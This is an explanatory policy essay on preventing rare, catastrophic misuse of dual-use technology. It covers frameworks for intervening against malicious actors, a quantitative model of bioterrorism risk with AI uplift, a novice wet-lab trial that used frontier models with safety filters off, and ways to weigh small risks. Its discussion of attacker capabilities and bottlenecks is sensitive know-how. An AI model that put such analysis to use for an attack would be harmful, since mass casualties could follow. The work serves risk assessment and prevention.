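# Rare but Catastrophic Misuse of Technology: Restricting the Technology or Stopping the Malicious Actor

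## What is catastrophic misuse, and where can it be stopped?

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill very many people or do damage on a comparable scale. The term excludes accidents. A laboratory leak can kill as many people as an attack, but better training and sturdier equipment help against leaks and do little against a person who wants to release the pathogen. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Oxford AI policy researchers Anderljung and Hazell (2023) likewise define misuse of AI as its intentional use for harmful ends, which excludes incompetence. People will disagree about what is harmful, as they acknowledge, but mass killing is an easy case.

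Most of the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. The hard case is a technology that nearly everyone uses well but that a very few people could use to do enormous damage. The problem would be easier if most users were dangerous, because a ban would then prevent few beneficial uses, or if each misuse did only modest harm, because society could then tolerate some misuse and punish the culprits, as it does with cars and kitchen knives.

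Threats of punishment would deter some of the few people who would use a technology to cause a catastrophe. A gang that wants money, for example, has reasons to avoid prison. Others are undeterrable, meaning they would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual" in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The motives he has in mind include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

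A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are public. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see what users ask it and cut off their access, but it can do neither once the parameters are public.

### From intention to harm

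Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, someone who intends harm must acquire the capabilities to cause it. Next, they use those capabilities and the harm reaches its victims. Finally, society responds by punishing the culprit, compensating victims or changing its rules. Other people can intervene at each stage.

Automated fraud shows how this works. In spear phishing, a fraudster sends a message tailored to one victim, posing as someone the victim trusts, to get a password or a payment. This used to be slow because someone had to choose the victim, research them and write the message. In 2018 researchers built a system that sent phishing messages on Twitter far faster than a human operator could, and in a small experiment people clicked on its messages about as often as on the human's. The quality of text produced by language models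 has improved greatly since then.

At the first stage, the developer of a language model can try to stop it from producing such messages. This is technology restriction, which means any rule or practice that limits whether a technology is developed, published, sold or made accessible. It works rather badly against fraud. Phishing messages look much like marketing emails, so a filter strict enough to catch phishing will also catch marketing. A motivated fraudster can also retrain a model to write what he wants.

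Besides a model, the attacker needs working email accounts and somewhere for the money to go. Control of materials, the second kind of response, targets physical or commercial inputs like these. Anderljung and Hazell put it at the same stage as restrictions on AI itself, since both deny the attacker part of what he needs. The two are still worth separating, because an input can stay scarce long after the software has spread everywhere.

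Once the fraudster has sent his messages, defences can still limit the damage. Mail filters discard most of the messages, and a bank may hold a large transfer to an unfamiliar account. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in blocking it. The language models that write phishing messages can also help to screen them out. Such defences add to a society's resilience, which is its ability to resist, absorb and recover from attacks, whoever carries them out.

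The police and the courts act at the last stage. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer network is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The response can also affect parties that did nothing wrong, such as banks. American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to spend on security. Officials also learn from past incidents. After a Harvard student used an early language model in 2019 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, the federal government added checks for automated submissions to its comment website.

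Actor targeting, or measures aimed at the people who intend harm, can work at several points on the chain. Deterrence works before the chain begins, by changing what people intend to do. Arrest and prosecution usually come at the end. Detection can happen at any point. For example, a company that hosts a language model can log suspicious requests, check new customers against lists of known scammers, and give the police a name if they bring a warrant. In doing so, the company both controls access to the technology and looks for offenders.

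Measures near the start of the chain tend to be blunter than later ones. A model's developer rarely knows why someone is asking how to break into a network, and that person's job may be to protect it. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a rule against all text about violence, which would also stop the model from discussing many novels. They therefore prefer later measures where those are good enough. Societies mostly take this approach already. Police, for example, spend more time responding to crimes than trying to prevent them.

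Much of this reasoning fails for mass killing. Fraud happens often, each loss is fairly small, and banks get better at stopping it, but after a catastrophe there may be little left to improve. Courts cannot compensate the dead, and the threat of prison does not deter some actors. Defence may also be weak, as it is against nuclear weapons. Prevention therefore has to rely more on measures early in the chain. Anderljung and Hazell roughly agree, holding that restricting capabilities makes most sense when the possible harm is severe, later measures are inadequate, and the restriction can target misuse without disrupting much else.

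One of Anderljung and Hazell's cases concerns chemistry. In 2021, two researchers showed that a drug discovery model could be used to list toxic molecules. Within hours it had produced more than 40,000, and it predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell would limit access to such models, but they think measures outside AI probably matter more, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders.

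### Joy, Kurzweil and Dyson

The argument about where to interfere is older than today's AI. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics to require neither, so that individuals and small groups could cause disasters with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also warned that engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves, so one release could grow without limit.

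Joy considered defences and rejected them. He thought missile defence had been a fantasy, and that a proposed shield of protective nanomachines might attack living things. On genetic engineering, he said little more than that similar difficulties applied, which is weak support for so broad a conclusion. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later wrote into international law. He acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. Because the new technologies were commercial, with no clear division between civilian and military work, inspection would have to be on an unprecedented scale and would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

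The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and even defended Joy against people who thought them impossible, but he objected that Joy's remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry, so no one could abandon it as they might a single project. Trying to abandon it, he wrote, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people, including terrorists. In the Communications of the ACM version, he introduces this as his most important point.

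Kurzweil did want some "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers might agree, for instance, never to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He would add regulators, defences specific to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He took encouragement from computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He acknowledged that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but argued that society would respond far more intensely to something lethal. He may be right, but the defences against computer viruses improved through many survivable attacks, and an intense response to a first catastrophic attack could still come too late. He put the case more starkly in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), saying that these technologies "cannot be stopped"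 and that the task is to develop defences and legal standards in time.

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. According to Dyson's account, published two years later in The New York Review of Books, Joy took an extreme precautionary position, and Dyson was asked to argue an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting. On the libertarian view, one must weigh risks against benefits and count lost freedom among the harms of any ban. Dyson agreed that the dangers were real, but he rejected Joy's proposal to place dangerous knowledge under international control and to give up the pursuit of some of it, which he regarded as censorship. He cited John Milton, who argued in 1644 against the licensing of books. Milton accepted that authorities should keep a watchful eye on books and "thereafter" punish the harmful ones. Dyson thought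 experiments should be treated the same way.

That word is the weakest part of the position. England could survive a bad book and prosecute the printer, but a sufficiently lethal pathogen would leave hardly anyone able to prosecute. *Weapons and Hope*, an editorial by Kevin Finneran in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attributes a further premise to Dyson, that no one can predict early in a major development how large the risks or benefits will be, so it is wrong to forgo the benefits. But if no one can predict the risks, we can't be sure there will be time to deal with them.

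Dyson's own best example is also a restriction imposed in advance. When biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, they halted the experiments everywhere for ten months, before anyone had been harmed, and then wrote rules that banned the most dangerous ones. Dyson admired this because the scientists had done it voluntarily. He also praised the American renunciation of biological weapons, as Joy had. So all three men accepted that some things should not be done, but they disagreed about how much to give up and who should decide.

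### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises the problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention once it is made.

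Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both quoted phrases.

The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
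- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and so no dependable way to solve problems of coordination between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion. An attack that killed ten million people would be catastrophic misuse by any ordinary standard, but its death toll would be less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold. Estimates of "catastrophe" that use different thresholds therefore can't be compared without some care.

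Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident that it is false. It covers misuse, but also wars that a new weapon makes tempting, harms that build up from millions of small actions, and accidents. He calls the misuse case a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

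A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world would count as vulnerable. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

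He lists four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual wide range of human motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom expects only limited protection from the first two, and argues that a general ability to stabilise the world would need the last two. His list does not exactly match the four responses on the Misuse Chain. Policing is an extreme form of actor targeting. Changing motives acts on people before they form any plan. Global governance is more a means of getting every country to apply the other measures than a separate way of stopping an attacker. Bostrom includes control of materials among his narrower countermeasures, along with secrecy and deterrence, and he brings in defence when he says that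 a period of vulnerability can end once protection becomes affordable.

Neither scheme requires choosing only one response. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that members of the public do not buy their own machines. This would restrict a technology, control a material and show who was ordering what. Combining measures can also stop more attempts. If three measures each stop half of all attempts, and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in eight gets through. But the failures are likely to be related, because an attacker with the skill to evade one measure will often evade the next, in which case more than one in eight would get through.

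Measures can also be used in sequence. When a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it, and Bostrom thinks screening job applicants there could make a real difference for the first few years. As the technique becomes easier, screening covers a shrinking share of the people who could use it, so another measure has to be ready by then.

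## How likely is it that a few malicious people cause a catastrophe?

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic. Attempts to get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are fairly common, but deaths from them are rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, collects counts from several sources. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. For biological agents alone, there were 130 attempts and 26 successes. Yet terrorist attacks with biological agents killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States.

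Such a record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a year, there would still be about a 60% chance of going fifty years without one. The databases also miss plots that police stopped quietly or plotters abandoned. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

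### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and it wanted to kill large numbers of people. Righetti cites estimates that the sect was worth between $500 million and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. By comparison, Iraq's biological weapons programme cost about $80 million.

The sect Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons and failed. In 1993 it released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no one was hurt. Its work on botulinum toxin also failed, possibly because its equipment wasn't sterile. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues give the fullest account of these programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which they interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. At the launch,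 Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. His remarks appear in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from CNAS, the think tank that published the study.

The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In 1994 it sprayed the nerve agent sarin at the homes of three judges in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring hundreds, and the police did not connect the attack to the sect. On 20 March 1995 its members left punctured bags of liquid sarin on the Tokyo subway. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. Jonathan Tucker, in his *Introduction* to *Toxic Terror*, puts the death toll at a dozen and thinks a conventional bombing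 would probably have killed more people.

Aum had money and scientists but did not get a working biological weapon. It did have sarin, but leaving bags of it on trains was a crude way to release it. A nerve agent also does not multiply in its victims as a virus does, so the sarin could harm only people who came near it.

Aum's failure at biology despite its wealth is reassuring, but the sect kept trying after its failures, and the police overlooked it after the Matsumoto attack. Biology was also harder in the 1990s than it is now. Some experts told Righetti that Aum might have pursued viruses if it had had access to modern methods. However, a single case is not enough to estimate a probability.

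### Righetti's model

Righetti instead breaks the risk into parts and estimates each one. He considers only attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. Aum had too many members to qualify. An attack counts if it starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a threshold far below Bostrom's 1.2 billion deaths.

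Six numbers go into the model:

1. How many people have the money to buy the equipment, which experts put at $10,000 to $100,000.
2. The share of them who could make a known virus as complex as influenza, given a working laboratory and no interference from the police.
3. The share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as checks by DNA suppliers, setting up a workplace and avoiding arrest.
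4. The share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of work.
5. The chance that a release starts an epidemic.
6. The number of deaths if it does.

The third number is the share who get through, as the report's detailed tables and totals show. The summary tables mislabel it as the share "caught or stopped".

Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM, and everyone else. Arrows in the table mark the numbers he changes when he supposes that AI has improved.

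| Estimate | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
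| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The evidence for these numbers is very uneven. Statistics on degrees and wealth support the first, and the history of natural pandemics supports the last. Experts disagree strongly about laboratory skill. Some told Righetti that even someone with a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, while others said most novices could manage with online courses. He combined several sources, including a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

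He also allowed for people giving up. Of those who put in one month of work, he assumed that about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. Even so, based on the survey's median answers, people who keep going for at least a year would account for 63% of the successes among science graduates.

The share of people who would try is the hardest number to estimate. Many terrorists want attention or political change more than they want deaths, and an epidemic would kill their own side too. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen a contagious pathogen if they could have made one, and got a rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. He also considered plots to assassinate American presidents, at about 0.1 per million people a year. He settled on 0.03 per million science graduates a year. He set the rate for biology PhDs ten times higher because they are more aware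 of the option and more likely to succeed. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, for example, was an anthrax researcher.

Righetti's 20% chance of an epidemic is itself the product of three guesses: a 40% chance that any known design could start one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Multiplying them gives 16%, which he rounds up to 20%.

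### Multiplying it out

Of 150,000 biology PhDs, 20% (30,000) could make the virus, and 65% of those (19,500) would also get past the other obstacles. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there are 0.00585 attacks a year, or about one every 170 years. One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.12% a year. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the average is about 2,900 deaths a year.

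Repeating this calculation for the other two groups and adding the results gives a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic, which matches Righetti's figure. But it also gives about 3,800 deaths a year, not the 2,000 he reports, and the deaths attributed to biology PhDs alone exceed his total.

The difference arises because he gave each input a range instead of a single number. He had a computer draw 100,000 random combinations from the ranges and reported the median result, which half of the combinations exceed. The ranges are very lopsided. For deaths, his range runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and its midpoint in terms of ratios is 1 million, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end. His 2.5 million is closer to an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Multiplying by an average gives a bigger answer than the median, which probably explains most of the gap. The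 median for all three groups together is also not the sum of the three separate medians, so the match at 0.15% is partly luck.

The average over all of Righetti's simulations would be higher than his median of 2,000 deaths a year, because the worst combinations of values are so much worse than the typical one. For example, his low, middle and high values for the share of biology PhDs who would try to cause a catastrophe are 0.03, 0.3 and 3 per million. If these were equally likely, the median would be 0.3 per million, but the average would be 1.1.

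His ranges are wide, and he thinks each has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The annual chance of an epidemic ranges from 0.02% to 1.4%, and the expected deaths from 146 to 35,000 a year. He estimates that 89,000 people have the ability today, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000.

### If AI improved by a stated amount

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. In the second, AI helps science graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at seven out of nine on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

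With no new safeguards, the number of capable people would rise about elevenfold, to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% (90% range 0.15% to 12.75%). If these rates stayed constant, one would expect such an epidemic about once in 95 years instead of once in 670. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (range 1,200 to 305,000).

The chance of an epidemic rises proportionally less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable are less likely to try. In the hand calculation, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk today, but about a fifth after the improvement, when science graduates account for about 60%. Police who wanted to watch the likely attackers would then have to look well beyond the few people with specialist training.

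Better skills account for only part of the increase. Righetti also assumes that people outside the PhD group would be twice as willing to try once they had a better chance of succeeding. That is plausible, but no trial has measured it. Without that assumption, the hand calculation gives an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

If AI could also help discover new dangerous viruses, he estimates a 1.3% chance a year and 52,000 expected deaths. All these figures leave out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating them as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems of that ability.

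Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) made their own estimates with the model. Their medians were a little lower than Righetti's. They put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1% today, with a 90% range of 0.01% to 1%, and at 0.6% after the improvement, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These estimates give only limited support to Righetti's, because the reviewers had read the draft first, which may have anchored them. Some reviewers' 90% ranges also did not overlap.

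### A trial with novices

Laboratory skill is the easiest of the disputed factors to test. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. AI provides large uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored about 5% on biology tests with the internet alone and over 17% with language models as well.

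*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Righetti was one of the senior authors. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

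The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used cannot reproduce by itself. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The team had decided in advance that its main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

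There were some signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the easiest core task, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also got further through most of the steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate.

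So few people finished that the main result is very noisy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main comparison is compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by as much as 2.62, which would mean a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%.

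Righetti also uses a ten-point rise in his scenario. The same rise would mean less in the trial, because the tasks there were easier than making influenza. Still, the trial gives good evidence against a very large effect from the 2025 models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Most forecasters had expected higher success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%.

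The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after seeing the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the threshold is higher than Righetti's, so they can't be used to check his 0.15% estimate.

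### Why the novices gained little

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. This would fit Danzig's view of Aum. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". To investigate this, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with researchers at RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One step involved only choosing the right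 materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle.

But according to the notebooks, many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) finished. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those without a workable plan might have failed at the manual work anyway. However, they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and cope better with badly written questions. If so, part of the barrier in 2025 was a software fault that is already gone.

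Some of SecureBio's scientists think people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge in general. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine laboratory skills, which they think people can learn in days to months, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which they think takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI managed the easiest core task within eight weeks, more than the team had expected. But only 18% and 12% managed the other two, even with equipment and materials provided. Each skill may be easy to learn, but nearly everyone struggled to complete a whole sequence of tasks.

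Users may also have got less help from the models than was available. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task, so more use alone would probably not have helped much.

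### What such trials can show about a determined attacker

The 2025 trial is out of date as a measure of AI because four new frontier models came out while it was running. In early November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, and expected that such trials could find more uplift. The forecasters were more cautious. Their median prediction, made after they saw the first result, was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. They had overestimated AI the first time, so they may have overcorrected.

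A member of the trial team, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year. Companies would keep releasing models between trials and tighten the safeguards if a trial found a problem. He notes that this works only if companies can reverse a release, which rules out open-weight models.

Even an up-to-date trial measures the average effect on ordinary volunteers, whereas the risk comes from unusual people. The volunteers had 156 hours each and could not study at home. In Righetti's estimates, most of the successes come from people who keep trying for a year or more. An eight-week trial can't show whether AI would help such people more than the average volunteer, by getting them past the points where they would be stuck, or less, because they would have worked it out eventually.

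The results hint at how much the individual matters. Without AI, 18% of participants completed one of the two harder core tasks and 12% completed the other. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% would have completed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. Successes were concentrated in a few able or persistent people, which average success rates don't show.

In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to buy materials, build a laboratory or hide from the police, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial tested only novices. People with some training may gain more from AI, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

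No laboratory trial can measure how many people would want to start an epidemic, but in Righetti's model this number matters as much as their skill. If AI's only effect were to raise science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, the model's expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If its only effect were that more graduates tried to start an epidemic, reaching one in a million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both effects, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

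## How should a small chance of a very large harm be weighed?

Righetti's central estimate of the chance that a lone attacker or small group starts a deadly epidemic is 0.15% a year, which sounds small enough to ignore. But such risks accumulate. If the chance of an event is p in each year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

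1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one such event over 30 years is about 4% if the annual chance is 0.15%, and about 26% if it is 1%. The two ends of Righetti's range, 0.02% and 1.4% a year, give 0.6% and 34%.

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, applied the same arithmetic to the 2005 flooding of New Orleans. The Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of such a flood at 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over thirty years. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, he argues that politicians neglect these risks partly because they hold office for short periods. At 0.15% a year, a president who serves four years has only a 0.6% chance of facing the epidemic, but would certainly have to pay to prevent it.

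The formula also assumes that the annual chance stays the same, which is doubtful when weapons and defences are changing quickly. If a 1% annual chance fell to 0.1% after ten years, the chance over thirty years would be about 11% instead of 26%.

### Expected value and break-even

The simplest decision rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people, as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami did, and occurs once a century. That is an average of 2,500 deaths a year, so sirens and public education would be worth a moderate cost. Moving people away from the coast would mostly cost too much, because one has to compare each year's cost with that year's expected loss, not with the whole loss from a tsunami.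 Similarly, one has to compare a 26% chance of catastrophe over thirty years with the cost of a restriction over all thirty years, not with its cost in one year.

By this rule, a restriction is worthwhile if:

annual risk removed × loss > annual cost

Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and count each death as a loss of $7 million, a figure Posner has used. The total loss is $7 trillion. A restriction that cut the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.15% to 0.05%, would be worth $7 billion a year. That would justify a cost of $3 billion a year but not $20 billion. Changing the probability tenfold in either direction changes the verdict:

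| Annual risk removed | Expected benefit a year | At a cost of $3 billion | At a cost of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $0.7 billion | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 0.1 points | $7 billion | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1 point | $70 billion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

At a cost of $3 billion, breaking even requires lowering the annual chance of an attack by about 0.04 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one attack about every 2,300 years. The top of Righetti's range is 70 times the bottom, so all three rows are compatible with it.

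Officials can sometimes judge a regulation without knowing the probabilities. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, gives the example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for such cases. It can't settle the example in the table, because the break-even point falls inside the range of plausible estimates, but it does show how large a reduction in risk someone must expect from the restriction to support it.

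Posner has also calculated how likely an attack must be to justify a given amount of spending on prevention. According to Reason, he put the cost of an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, with $700 trillion for the deaths and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That spending would break even if the annual chance of an attack were 1 in 500,000, and Posner thought the real chance was much higher. However, his figure assumes that the research removes the whole risk. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the annual chance of an attack would have to be 1 in 5,000 to break even.

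The world also faces many possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if preventing each one would be worth its cost, preventing all of them may not be. In an extreme case, if ten precautions each cost a tenth of everyone's income, any one of them might be worth taking, but taking all ten would leave no income to live on.

### Planning for the worst case

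Some people distrust expected value when the probabilities are so uncertain. An alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, however unlikely that case is. In an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would want B if they had no idea of the odds, but they might prefer A if they knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million.

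B is attractive partly because it gives up so little. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited situations where people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could suffer something unacceptable if they chose otherwise. Gardiner based a precautionary principle for regulation on these conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic.

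Sunstein objects that people usually care about what they would give up. Anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, but removing the risk of the worst outcomes from AI would also mean losing large gains in health, safety and wealth. A society that spent heavily to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have no money left to address a terrible but less than catastrophic hazard that has a 90% chance of happening.

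He doesn't reject maximin altogether. Economists often complain that it assumes an infinite dislike of risk, and he replies that their complaint presupposes probabilities, which nobody has in these cases. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one loses by avoiding it. People can often give rough answers to both questions without probabilities. For misuse, the answers depend on the restriction. Very few people would miss published instructions for making a virus deadlier, so Rawls's conditions nearly hold for restricting them, but not for banning DNA synthesis, which laboratories worldwide use for harmless work.

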